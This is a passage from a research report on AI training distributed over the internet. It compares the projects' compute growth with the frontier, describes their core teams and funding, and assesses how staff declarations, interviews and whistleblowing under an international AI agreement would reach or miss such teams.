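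The 20-fold rate depends heavily on its small starting point. A run 600,000 times smaller than the largest in Epoch AI's data would have taken about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which Covenant AI's network could do in 15 seconds. Early projects could grow very fast by using a few proper servers, but later projects can't repeat that step.

More recent growth has been slower, though the rate depends heavily on which runs and dates one picks:

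| Comparison | Growth in FLOP | Time | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, by publication | 8-fold | 16 months | 4.8-fold |
| INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, by start of training | 8-fold | 11 months | 9.7-fold |
| INTELLECT-1 to Consilience, by last upload | 4.8-fold | 9 months | 8-fold |
| INTELLECT-1 to the largest run published by October 2026 (still Covenant-72B) | 8-fold | 23 months | 3-fold |

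At a growth rate of 4.8-fold a year, internet-trained models would never catch up, because the frontier grows slightly faster. At 10-fold a year, they would catch up in about ten years. No row in the table shows growth close to 20-fold a year.

The table suggests that Epoch AI's forecast has not held so far. At 20-fold annual growth from INTELLECT-1, the largest run by March 2026 would have used about seven times as much compute as Covenant-72B. But two runs are very weak evidence about a trend, and one well-funded project could return growth to the forecast rate. Consilience would have come close if Nous Research had completed its plan of 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

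#### How many chips a network could attract

Epoch AI uses three comparisons to judge how long growth could last.

The volunteer network Folding@home peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network of that speed could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is 40 times what Covenant-72B took and about 1/25 of what Grok 4 took. Volunteers training a language model would probably fall short of this, because protein simulations split into small independent jobs that suit a home computer, while most methods for training a language model need each peer to hold the whole model.

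Epoch AI values the machines that run the Bitcoin network at about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times as much as Grok 4 used. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't train AI models, so the comparison shows only how much hardware people will buy if a network pays them. Bitcoin also has the advantage that anyone can verify a miner's work almost instantly, whereas Covenant AI relied on Gauntlet to estimate whether each update helped.

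The world's AI computing power was equivalent to about 15.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The largest data centres held the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2% of the total, so a small share of the world's chips would be enough to match them if those chips were idle and their owners agreed to lend them. Epoch AI considers it unfeasible to use most of the world's capacity.

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute. The 30-fold figure is another sign that Epoch AI's speed for Covenant AI's network, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, is too high. Folding@home was less than three times faster than that, but 35 times faster than 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

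Epoch AI says this room for growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Epoch AI's estimate fits a rate of four-fold a year, which is how fast the networks gain on the frontier. It would be right only if the ceiling rose five-fold every year.

This makes catching up look even less likely than Epoch AI suggests. Even if a network reached Bitcoin's scale in 2.8 years, the frontier would have grown about 100-fold by then and would still be about 16 times ahead. Catching up after five and a half years would require runs 14 million times larger than those of 2025, far beyond the 5,000-fold ceiling. The frontier might slow down before then, though, since keeping its pace would mean growing about 7,000-fold.

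### Claims of much larger models

Internet training is still short of frontier scale by a factor of at least 1,000, although some supporters say it has already reached the frontier. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, describes independent contributors as training "frontier-scale" models and closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Pluralis's June 2026 run, which the article mentions, used about 1/19,000 of Grok 4's compute. The claim about speed does at least resemble Epoch AI's growth rates.

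Other claims rely on parameter count. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, responded to the publicity around Covenant-72B with a press release saying it had trained a larger model, DiLoCoX-107B, eight months earlier. It developed the training method with the telecommunications company China Mobile and reports 357 times better communication efficiency than standard gradient averaging over 1 Gbps connections.

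DiLoCoX-107B has 48% more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its size doesn't show how much training it received. A short test on 1 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a run on 1 trillion tokens would take 1,000 times as much. DiLoCoX-107B would have needed about 750 billion tokens to match Covenant-72B's training compute.

0G Labs offers no comparison of this kind and does not compare the two models' performance. It calls the research behind DiLoCoX-107B peer-reviewed, but the paper it refers to is on a preprint server, which posts papers without peer review. It also said it had begun retraining the model in public, and promised to release the weights and benchmark results when it finished. Until it does, DiLoCoX-107B is evidence only that a low-communication method can run on a model of that size. Covenant-72B remains the largest internet-trained model whose compute and quality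 outsiders can check.

### The case for taking the gap less seriously

More cautious optimists accept that internet-trained models may never reach the frontier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, says that about five companies can currently afford to compete at the frontier, perhaps ten in the coming years. Universities, governments and independent groups can't, but they could pool their computers. In his view, this would change who has a say in AI even if the resulting models stayed behind, and it would matter more the closer they came to the frontier. Epoch AI likewise expects cheaper computing and better methods to keep internet-trained models from trailing too far.

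Pooling is limited by how many chips the participants have. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, examined a plan for European countries to link their data centres. It found that linking them would ease problems with electricity and political coordination, and would let Europe use chips that now sit in clusters too small for frontier work. But Europe had only about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the start of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. Even if all of Europe's chips joined a single run, they would provide less than half the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to the largest single sites.

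Better methods will not necessarily narrow the gap either, because the frontier companies can use them too. Google DeepMind, for example, is still developing DiLoCo. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a version for training across distant data centres that also tolerates hardware failures better. Such methods help scattered teams more than they help a company with fast private links, but at best they make a scattered chip as useful as one in a data centre, which can't make up for having a thousandth as many chips.

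The optimists' case becomes much stronger if the frontier stops moving, as it would under an agreement that prevented companies from training anything larger than Grok 4. Internet-trained models would then close a 1,000-fold gap in 2.3 years at 20-fold growth a year, or in about 4.4 years at the 4.8-fold annual rate between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. A network the size of Folding@home would still be too small, so the organisers would have to attract hardware on a scale closer to Bitcoin's. Each improvement in training methods during those years would also help by lowering the compute needed to match Grok 4's ability.

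## Who does the work in these projects

A network could attract thousands more chips without recruiting many more experts, because most people who supply hardware neither design the training nor run it. Internet-distributed training involves three roles:

- **Method designers** work out how to train with less communication. They invented DiLoCo, DeMo and SparseLoCo, for example.
- **Run operators** choose the model and its training data, maintain the software and fix problems during the run.
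- **Compute contributors** supply the chips and usually run software that the operators give them.

Method designers and run operators make up the core team, and the same person often does both jobs. A project can also do without its own method designers, as Prime Intellect did when it used Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method to train INTELLECT-1.

### How large the core teams are

Paper authorship gives a rough first count of the people involved. The INTELLECT-3 report by Senghaas and colleagues has 22 authors, and the Covenant-72B report by Lidin and colleagues has nine. The original DeMo paper has three, and dendriteholdings credits four people with Teutonic-I. Three Pluralis papers each list a different pair of first two authors, with no one repeated, so at least six people have worked on its methods.

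| Project | People named | Employer | Location | Who is publicly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | 22 | Prime Intellect; one author was partly at another company, ellamind | San Francisco, some remote | Core team and some contributors |
| Nous Research | 3 | Nous Research; Diederik Kingma had joined Anthropic | New York, some remote | Core team, though one founder goes by a pseudonym |
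| Covenant AI | 9 | Six at Covenant AI, two at Mila, one with no employer listed | Montreal for the two at Mila; not given for the rest | Core team only |
| Teutonic | 4 | Credited to the Bittensor subnet, not a company | Not given | Organisers only |
| Pluralis | At least 6 | Pluralis Research | Not confirmed | Core team |

The author lists make some teams look larger than they were. All four include at least one founder: Vincent Weisser and Johannes Hagemann at Prime Intellect, Jeffrey Quesnelle at Nous Research, Sam Dare at Covenant AI, and Jacob Steeves at Teutonic. Founders of small companies may do a lot of the research, but they also raise money and manage people, and the lists don't show how they divided their time. The lists also count part-time contributors the same as full-time ones.

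In other ways, the author lists undercount the people involved. INTELLECT-3 lists 22 authors but omits everyone at Z.ai who trained its base model. DeMo lists three, without the LambdaClass engineers who help develop Psyche. Covenant-72B lists nine, without the people who supplied the machines.

The lists also cover people who did different jobs. DeMo lists the people who designed an optimizer, while the four people listed for Teutonic organised a contest in which others did the training. The lists therefore don't show that Prime Intellect needed seven times as many people as Nous Research to do the same work.

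The counts for successive models also can't be added together, because they overlap. The INTELLECT-1 report lists Sami Jaghouar and Jack Min Ong as lead authors, and both are also among INTELLECT-3's 22 authors. The same people carried much of the experience from one run to the next.

#### Staff numbers at Prime Intellect

Job sites give a rough idea of how Prime Intellect has grown. Wellfound's *Culture and benefits at Prime Intellect*, a listing from the company's early days, gives 1 to 10 employees and locations in San Francisco and Berlin. TrueUp lists 30 people, while hotfix.jobs lists 51 to 200.

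The two later figures may both be right, because they probably come from different dates. TrueUp shows no valuation for the company, which suggests its entry is older than the July 2026 funding round, while the hotfix.jobs entry includes that round. Neither number comes from the company, which described itself as "a small team" when it announced the funding.

Most of the staff probably work in the San Francisco Bay Area, where 26 of the 29 open jobs on TrueUp were based, although ten could be done remotely. Only four of the jobs were in research, while ten were in software engineering and five in business operations and programme management. This suggests that only a small share of the staff could design a new training method.

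Headcount is also becoming a poorer guide to how much work a team can do. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 AI agents rewrote Prime Intellect's coding tool in two weeks, using over 200 billion tokens. The company has an interest in making its tool look impressive, and rewriting a program is easier than inventing a training method because the old version shows what the new one should do. But much of a run operator's work is software engineering, so a small team with good agents may maintain software that once needed a larger team.

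### From two founders to a billion-dollar company

Prime Intellect's founders, Weisser and Hagemann, announced the company in April 2024. Rowe (2024), in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, reported its first funding round. Hagemann had researched large-scale model training at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Weisser had led AI work at Molecule and helped start VitaDAO, a "decentralized science" collective, so he knew how to organise an online community.

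Their original plan had four steps, which Prime Intellect (2024) set out at the launch:

1. Gather computing power from many suppliers on one platform.
2. Develop software for training across scattered machines.
3. Train open models with other people.
4. Launch a system through which contributors would own the models collectively.

Prime Intellect's business grew mainly from renting out computing power, and the company later added tools and services for training models. It raised another $15 million in February 2025 in a round led by Founders Fund, according to Sacra's profile of the company.

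In July 2026, Prime Intellect announced a $130 million Series A, the largest round so far, and said its total funding was over $150 million (*$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*). That total is consistent with its earlier rounds of $5.5 million and $15 million. The announcement does not mention a valuation, but Axios (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) both reported $1 billion. SiliconANGLE attributed the figure to the company.

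The company's 1 July filing with the US financial regulator shows a smaller amount. It had sold $82.5 million of equity to nine investors, out of $85 million on offer, according to edgar.tools' summary of the filing, *Prime Intellect raises $82.5M in private equity offering* (2026). The other $47.5 million of the announced total may have come from a separate offering or later sales.

By July 2026 the company had more than 6,000 customers and was bringing in revenue at a rate of over $100 million a year. It had reached this level in under a year. Some of the revenue comes from renting out chips, which can earn a lot without a large staff, so the total is consistent with the company's description of itself as a small team.

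### How Nous Research became a company

Nous Research started as a group of volunteers who worked together online. Quesnelle, Karan Malhotra, Shivani Mitra and a researcher known as Teknium founded the company in 2023, according to The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round for decentralized AI project*. Nous announced its first funding, $5.2 million, in January 2024, and its rounds that year brought the total to about $20 million.

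The founders did not plan to use a blockchain at first. Malhotra told Fortune that they were "crypto native" but had been cautious about it until their breakthrough in distributed training. He then came to see a blockchain as the only way to organise such a large public run.

Investors from the cryptocurrency industry paid for much of Nous Research's early growth. Fortune (2025) reported in April of that year a $50 million round that came almost entirely from Paradigm, a cryptocurrency venture capital firm. The round's $1 billion "token valuation" was for digital tokens that the company had not yet issued, so it isn't directly comparable with Prime Intellect's valuation.

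By 2026 the company's main product was Hermes, a software agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer or a rented server. Users can run it themselves or pay $20 to $200 a month for a hosted version, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). In October, Nous Research confirmed a larger funding round of $90 million. Cadena 3's *Nous Research alcanza una valoración de $1.5 mil millones* (2026) put the company's total funding at $158 million and its annualised revenue in mid-September at about $36 million. Nous Research expected that revenue to pass $100 million by the end of the year.

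Nous Research raised the new money to help sell Hermes to businesses, not to finish Consilience. Its leadership has also changed. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) names Dillon Rolnick as chief executive, a job that Quesnelle, one of DeMo's designers, held in April 2025.

The company still operates in some ways like an online group. starthere.co's *Nous Research*, a directory entry from before the 2025 funding round, lists it in New York but describes the work as remote.

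### Links with universities and larger companies

The core teams are small, but they draw on outside expertise. The clearest case is Kingma, one of the DeMo paper's three authors, who had spent years among the people who build frontier models. He co-founded OpenAI and co-invented Adam, the optimizer AdamW is based on. In October 2024, about two months before the paper appeared, he announced that he was joining Anthropic. He may have done his part of the work before he moved, and his new job doesn't show that Anthropic had any role in DeMo.

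Covenant AI worked with Benjamin Thérien and Eugene Belilovsky of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Thérien helped develop SparseLoCo, and both have published research on how DiLoCo behaves with many peers. Someone who designs training methods can therefore contribute significantly to a run while working for a university that neither owns the chips nor operates the run.

Prime Intellect and Nous Research are also connected through their founders and investors, though they chose different training methods. Distributed Global, an investment firm, co-led the first funding rounds of both companies, and Nvidia invested in both in 2026. The individual investors in Prime Intellect's first round included "Shivani (Nous Research)", presumably Nous Research's co-founder Shivani Mitra.

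### What run operators need to know

Publishing a training method doesn't give readers all the skills they need to use it. INTELLECT-3 shows the kind of problem that operators have to solve, even though it was trained in one data centre.

During reinforcement learning, the model's answers grew longer, and the chips started to run out of memory. For an answer of 48,000 tokens, each chip had to store:

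46 layers × 48,000 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 18 GB

This was only for the intermediate results needed to compute the gradient. Some of the harder tasks needed answers of at least 64,000 tokens, so Senghaas and colleagues tried two solutions:

- **Splitting each answer between two chips.** This made room for up to 256,000 tokens, but it halved the number of answers the cluster could process in parallel and made the results less accurate.
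- **Moving the intermediate results to the servers' main memory.** This raised the limit to 72,000 tokens, which was enough. The faster version of the software had a fault that gradually used up memory, so the team used a slower version and lost only about 0.1% in efficiency.

The team also found that, beyond a certain number, adding servers to generate answers hardly increased the output. They stopped treating the servers as one large system and had the control software send work to each one separately. After that, output grew in proportion to the number of servers.

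Problems like these require people who understand both the hardware and the mathematics, because a change that saves memory can make the model worse in ways that are easy to miss. Teams training over the internet also have to deal with unreliable peers. When Covenant-72B's progress slowed, for example, its team had to decide whether to change the training settings or look for a fault in the network.

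Dell Technologies Capital, an investor in Prime Intellect, wrote in July 2026 that people who can run frontier-scale post-training are as scarce as computing power. The firm profits if customers believe this, because Prime Intellect sells a way around the shortage, but the problems in the INTELLECT-3 run make the claim plausible.

The shortage may matter less as companies turn this knowledge into software. Prime Intellect publishes its training tools and runs them for customers who lack a research team. One customer, the corporate card company Ramp, used Prime Intellect's platform to train a model with 35 billion parameters. SiliconANGLE reports that Ramp's model can do some spreadsheet searches more accurately than Claude Opus 4.6. Ramp adapted a model for a narrow task on someone else's platform, which is much easier than pre-training a large model across the internet. Still, a team that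 starts today can reuse solutions that earlier operators had to find.

### What compute contributors need to know

Contributing a machine takes much less expertise. Covenant-72B had the most demanding hardware requirements of the internet-distributed runs, but its core team prepared nearly everything else. The team converted the training text into tokens in advance and stored them online, and peers downloaded their shares before they needed them. A contributor mainly had to obtain a suitable server, open the necessary accounts, install the training software and keep it running.

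An experienced system administrator could do this without knowing how to choose a learning rate or design a model. Under Gauntlet, contributors could earn more with extra skill, but they didn't need it to take part.

INTELLECT-2's contributors needed even less knowledge of training, because their machines only generated answers. In either run, replacing one contributor with another would have changed little as long as the new machine was fast enough.

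#### Teutonic's miners need more skill

Teutonic's miners also supply hardware, but they make most of the training decisions that a core team makes in other projects. These decisions are difficult because the starting model is already good. A learning rate that is too high can make the model lose some of what it has learned, while one that is too low will improve it too little to win. The miner also has to guess which data will help, because the organisers have not named the test datasets. The high failure rate suggests that having a suitable machine was not enough to succeed.

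There is very little evidence about who these people are. dendriteholdings names the contest's four organisers but none of the miners, including the one who trained the released model. Some miners have Hugging Face accounts under names such as "scoutminer", which don't reveal an employer or a country.

The number of miners is just as uncertain. The contest's 203 winning submissions could have come from a handful of specialists or well over a hundred people, because one skilled person could have won many times and a single account could belong to a whole team. Any miners who submitted parameters from an existing model such as Qwen would have needed less training expertise than their results suggest.

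### Whether "small collective" is the right description

The core teams are small, and the known ones range from a few people to a few dozen. Even Prime Intellect's whole staff would be small for a company with its revenue.

Company employees now do most of the work that requires the most expertise, and most of them put their names on what they publish. Core teams at four companies, Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis, decided what to train and how to train it. Contributors could join or leave, but they did not vote on the data or choose when to stop. Calling these projects "collectives" is therefore mostly misleading, although Nous Research began as one and outside researchers, such as those at Mila, still take part in some projects.

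Teutonic comes closest to a real collective, because miners whom nobody has publicly identified make many of the training decisions. The organisers still choose the model's architecture, the test data and the rules for winning.

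## What monitoring by employer and workplace would see and miss

Governments that tracked AI researchers through their employers would quickly find most of today's core teams, because four of the five projects belong to companies and most of their staff put their names on their work. They would find far fewer of the people who supply the chips, and probably none of Teutonic's anonymous miners. No country has tried this kind of monitoring for AI, so the evidence comes from written proposals, past weapons inspections, and the make-up of the five projects.

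### What researchers have proposed

Researchers disagree about how much countries should rely on people to verify each other's compliance with an agreement. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) described ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. Only two depend mainly on people: encouraging whistleblowers, and inspecting AI developers, which includes interviewing their staff. The other eight concern data centres, chip factories, energy use, trade, payments and the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024) also emphasise places and machines in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace monitoring technology that isn't ready yet.

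*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. Three use technology in or around the chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, focuses even more on people. Its researchers drafted an agreement that restricts AI research as well as chips (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support the research restrictions. Eight target covert projects and twelve target organisations that have declared themselves,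 while only five monitor what known chips are doing.

#### How the measures would work

Many of these measures begin with a declaration. Scher expects organisations and individuals who are likely to do restricted research to identify themselves to inspectors. He names Prime Intellect, along with OpenAI and DeepSeek, as one that inspectors would already know about. An employer could leave people off the list it declares or send impostors in their place. Baker and colleagues suggest catching this by checking the list against publications and social media, testing whether people know what their job requires, and comparing the headcount with what such work normally takes.

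Inspectors could then interview the people they had identified. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would question researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct.

Whistleblowers need a way to talk that their employer can't monitor. Baker and colleagues propose that employers regularly send relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, nobody can tell who has reported something. During the visit, employees would say whether the parts of the employer's declarations about their own work are true. Someone who doesn't know of any violation may still notice that a declaration is wrong.

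Scher and colleagues propose protecting contractors, suppliers and relatives as well as employees, and offering whistleblowers asylum. Money could also help. They point to the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Inspectors could also follow researchers' careers. The MIRI draft includes monitoring their employment status and cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. Scher also lists financial intelligence, which might reveal hiring. Tracking researchers' travel is not among Scher's 28 mechanisms, Wasil and colleagues' ten methods or the draft's research checks, though intelligence agencies could presumably do it anyway.

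The strictest measures apply at work and include resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, and secure rooms where staff can't bring their own phones.

#### Why chips can't do the whole job

The MIRI draft would restrict new decentralised training methods that could let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. Someone could therefore break the agreement by designing such a method, without training a large model. Scher cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small, so inspectors would have to find the designers instead.

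### How many people inspectors would have to follow

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They report a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

The estimate of 5,000 people starts from the 2,708 names on the published contributor lists of six frontier models and adds an allowance for other companies. None of the six models came from the five internet-training projects, so a register of those 5,000 people would leave out most of the projects' core teams. They would be easy to add, because each team has at most a few dozen known members, but covering everyone who could learn the same work would mean following tens of thousands of people or more. Scher warns that governments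 could misuse such monitoring powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

Small teams also make whistleblowing less likely. Baker and colleagues explain that measures based on people work because large groups find it hard to keep a secret. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

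| Model | People named | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 9 | 9% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 287 | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 529 | 99.5% |

The 1% is invented, and real people influence each other. A small group can also choose its members carefully, which would lower the figures in the top two rows. But the comparison shows why a system that works for OpenAI or Meta could fail for a team the size of Covenant AI's. Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, whereas Covenant-72B's peers used roughly 135 chips at a time.

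### What interviews achieved in Iraq

Iraq is the best-known test of interviewing scientists for arms control. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered the country to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors visited sites, collected documents and questioned the people who had worked on the weapons.

For four years, Iraqi officials denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. Inspectors kept asking because the scientists' explanations were unconvincing, but it took other evidence to end the denial. Trade records showed that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 the government admitted to the programme. It admitted to filling bombs and warheads with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes,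 defected in August.

In 2002 and 2003 the interviews failed in the opposite way. The Security Council had given new inspectors the right to question scientists in private, but many of the scientists refused to talk without a witness or a tape recorder. Amir al-Saadi, the chemist who represented Iraq's government to the inspectors, insisted that the country had destroyed its banned weapons. The US government dismissed him as a liar, but after the invasion American-led search teams found no stockpiles.

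Interviews in Iraq gave inspectors contradictions to pursue, but they needed import records and an insider to expose the biological programme. Later, Iraq's denial was true, but interviews couldn't convince governments of that. Both problems would be worse with a scattered AI team. Iraq's scientists worked for a single government, at institutes that inspectors could visit, and their work required unusual supplies. An AI researcher may need only a laptop and access to someone else's chips.

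### Which people each measure would reach

The measures work very differently for the various people in an internet-distributed run:

| Measure | Core team at a company | Outside researchers and contractors | Compute contributors | Anonymous miners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff declarations | Yes | Only if their own employer must declare them | No | No |
| Office inspections and auditors | Only staff who work on site | No, unless inspectors also visit their employer | No | No |
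| Monitoring software on work devices | Yes, including remote staff | Only on devices that the rules cover | No | No |
| Interviews | Yes | Yes, once a paper or colleague names them | Those who have given their names | Not until someone identifies them |
| Whistleblowing | Yes, but few people could report | Yes | Yes, but they know less | Yes, if they come forward |
| Tracking of hiring and departures | Yes | Often misses side projects | No | No |

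Staff declarations would cover Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Covenant AI and Pluralis. Teutonic would be harder to cover, because its four named organisers work under the name of a Bittensor subnet instead of a company. Inspectors could require them to register as individuals, but that would still leave out the miners, who made most of the training decisions.

People can also work on a project without working for the company that runs it. Covenant-72B lists two authors at Mila, the Montreal research institute, and engineers from LambdaClass help develop Nous Research's Psyche. A declaration from Covenant AI or Nous Research would include these people only if the rules covered collaborators as well as employees. Diederik Kingma is a harder case, because a record of his move to Anthropic would have linked him to a frontier company but not to DeMo, which he had helped design.

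An office inspection would find even less. Inspectors in San Francisco could meet many of Prime Intellect's staff, but not those who worked elsewhere, and the chips could be in another country. Monitoring software on work devices would also cover remote employees, but only if they did the restricted work on those devices.

The MIRI draft would legally cover remote work across borders. In an example from Scher and colleagues, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each government would have to stop the part on its territory. The governments could still struggle to discover the work, because each would hold only part of the evidence.

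Some measures assume a large organisation. For example, Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that their employer is doing no restricted research. Covenant-72B's report lists nine authors, so five signatures would come from more than half the team, which probably has no separate divisions. Scher also expects that such statements would not work against a skilled violator.

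#### What contributors could tell inspectors

Compute contributors would rarely appear on a staff list, but they could be useful witnesses. Someone who supplied a server to Covenant-72B would know when the run took place, where the software came from and how large the model was. A Pluralis contributor would know less, having only a few of the model's layers. Neither could necessarily explain how the core team developed the method.

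Inspectors would first have to find these people. Prime Intellect named 18 of INTELLECT-2's contributors, but Covenant-72B's blockchain records list peer IDs without identifying their owners. Contributors could still come forward, so whistleblowing is the only measure in the table that could reach every group.

However, people report only what they recognise as wrong. Under today's laws these runs are ordinary open research, and most contributors have no reason to think about treaty violations. An agreement would first have to make certain training illegal and make that widely known. Scher therefore includes educating researchers about the rules, which makes whistleblowing more likely, though it doesn't detect anything itself.

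### The case that scattered teams could eventually escape

Much of the necessary knowledge is already public. The DiLoCo, DeMo and SparseLoCo papers describe their methods, and Prime Intellect and Nous Research have released working software. An agreement could restrict further publication, as the MIRI draft would, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. A new team wouldn't need to hire any of the methods' inventors, so tracking their careers wouldn't reveal the team.

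The projects have also shown that collaborators don't have to share an office, an employer or a country. Some don't give their real names. One of Nous Research's founders uses a pseudonym, and Teutonic's miners compete under account names. They do this openly and legally, but the same practices would leave inspectors without the contracts, office leases and staff directories that they use to follow people in other industries.

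Kryś and colleagues worry that a fully decentralised network could train or run a model with no obvious person or organisation to hold accountable. All five projects still depend on their core teams, but full decentralisation is a stated goal. Each step towards it would leave fewer people who could help inspectors stop a run.

AI agents could further reduce the number of people needed. Prime Intellect says it used them to rewrite its coding tool in October 2026. According to Thomas and colleagues, one agent divided up the job, and others planned the changes, wrote the code, reviewed it and tested it. The team cut back on human review by setting up automatic comparisons with the old program. The agents ran on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model, which Prime Intellect hosted itself.

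Scher thinks AI systems may do a large share of AI research, or even all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Somebody with enough chips could then do research without recruiting experts. Anyone can copy such a system, and Scher considers it much harder to detect than a human researcher. Interviews, job records and staff lists would become less useful because there would be fewer people to question or follow.

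Even a strict ban might leave enough people for a few small teams. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If the same share of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies continued, that would be 50 to 500 people, enough for five to 55 teams the size of Covenant-72B's. Scher calls his estimate speculative, and effort is not the same as headcount. These people would also have to find and trust each other.

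### Replies to that case

#### Open projects are easy to find

Members of a secret project would have difficulty finding each other without attracting attention. Today's projects recruit in public. Prime Intellect's website advertised what appear to be 33 jobs in October 2026, and several projects have issued open calls for people to supply chips. Bittensor's projects also advertise payments to strangers. A secret project would have to give up most of this public recruiting. Scher suggests that investigators could also pose as recruiters to catch researchers willing to break the law, so every approach from a stranger would carry some risk.

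Allowing anyone to join a training run makes its participants harder to identify, but it also lets inspectors in, which makes the run itself almost impossible to hide. Covenant-72B's peers downloaded the model and one another's updates, so an inspector with a suitable server could have joined anonymously and followed the training from inside.

#### Large runs need many people or large owners

Larger training runs have more potential informants. If each of Covenant-72B's 70 peer IDs had belonged to a different person, and each person had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would have been about 50%. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take 14,000 peers. If each peer had a different owner, even a 0.1% chance of each owner reporting would make at least one report practically certain. Baker and colleagues likewise expect whistleblower programmes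 to remain useful if developers split their training among many small clusters.

If one owner supplied many of the peers, fewer people could inform on the project. But owning thousands of chips also attracts attention. Lennart Heim, one of Baker's co-authors, and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about decentralised training were overstated because few companies own enough computing power for frontier models. Transformer adds that reinforcement learning could weaken this argument.

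#### Repeating a method is easier than improving it

A team using only published methods can repeat what others have done but can't overtake the frontier. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so anyone trying to advance the frontier needs large experiments, which are easier to detect. Few people have the skills to do this. None of the five projects has trained a model from scratch that comes close to the frontier.

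Prime Intellect's software rewrite fits the same distinction, because the agents had an old program to copy. Agents could also help a team a lot in repeating a published training method, because the team could check its results against the published ones. Agents would have no such guide for inventing a better method. If they become good at invention too, this reply will be much weaker, and Scher expects AI systems to take over much more of the research within several years.

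The distinction is reassuring if an agreement's purpose is to stop anyone from overtaking the strongest models, because a scattered team that repeats old methods is not an urgent threat to that goal. But if the agreement forbids all training above a certain size, the same team could break it with published methods and enough chips. Staff lists drawn up to find inventors could then miss the people who matter, those who can competently run the training.

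#### Governments could monitor AI agents too

AI agents might also help inspectors. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, and suggests checking what models are doing on known chips. Baker and colleagues propose training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. They acknowledge that people could remove this behaviour, but those people could become whistleblowers. Even if AI does all the engineering, humans may still manage the work and build and maintain the data centres.

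### Three kinds of evader

#### An open collective outside the agreement

A team that works openly in a country that has not signed would be easy to find. Its papers, software and calls for contributors would show what it was doing and probably who its members were. Scher recommends monitoring public research to find this sort of violator.

A team based outside the agreement would be hard to stop. Inspectors would have no right to interview its staff, visit its offices or demand a list of employees. Member governments could forbid their own residents to join, and the MIRI draft would require them to prevent residents from funding or otherwise assisting the work. They could also use sanctions or visa bans. Relying on people in many countries would be a weakness for such a team, because it would lose contributors and collaborators in every country that enforced the agreement. If enough chips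 and experts remained outside the agreement, better monitoring of people would make little difference.

#### A covert private group in a member country

Declarations and office inspections would miss a group that never registered. Wasil and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of inspecting developers, and note that small organisations are also harder to catch through whistleblowers. Governments would have to rely on informants, intelligence and search warrants. Scher thinks warrants could be productive because research is hard and people benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments.

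This group most resembles the scattered team that might escape monitoring. It could plausibly study training methods or post-train an open model without attracting much attention, since either can take few people and little computing power. Training a large model from scratch would require many more chips, and therefore more helpers or a bigger supplier. Scher expects rogue researchers with few resources to progress slowly, if at all, unless they discover a new approach to AI that needs far less computation.

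#### A state with scattered staff

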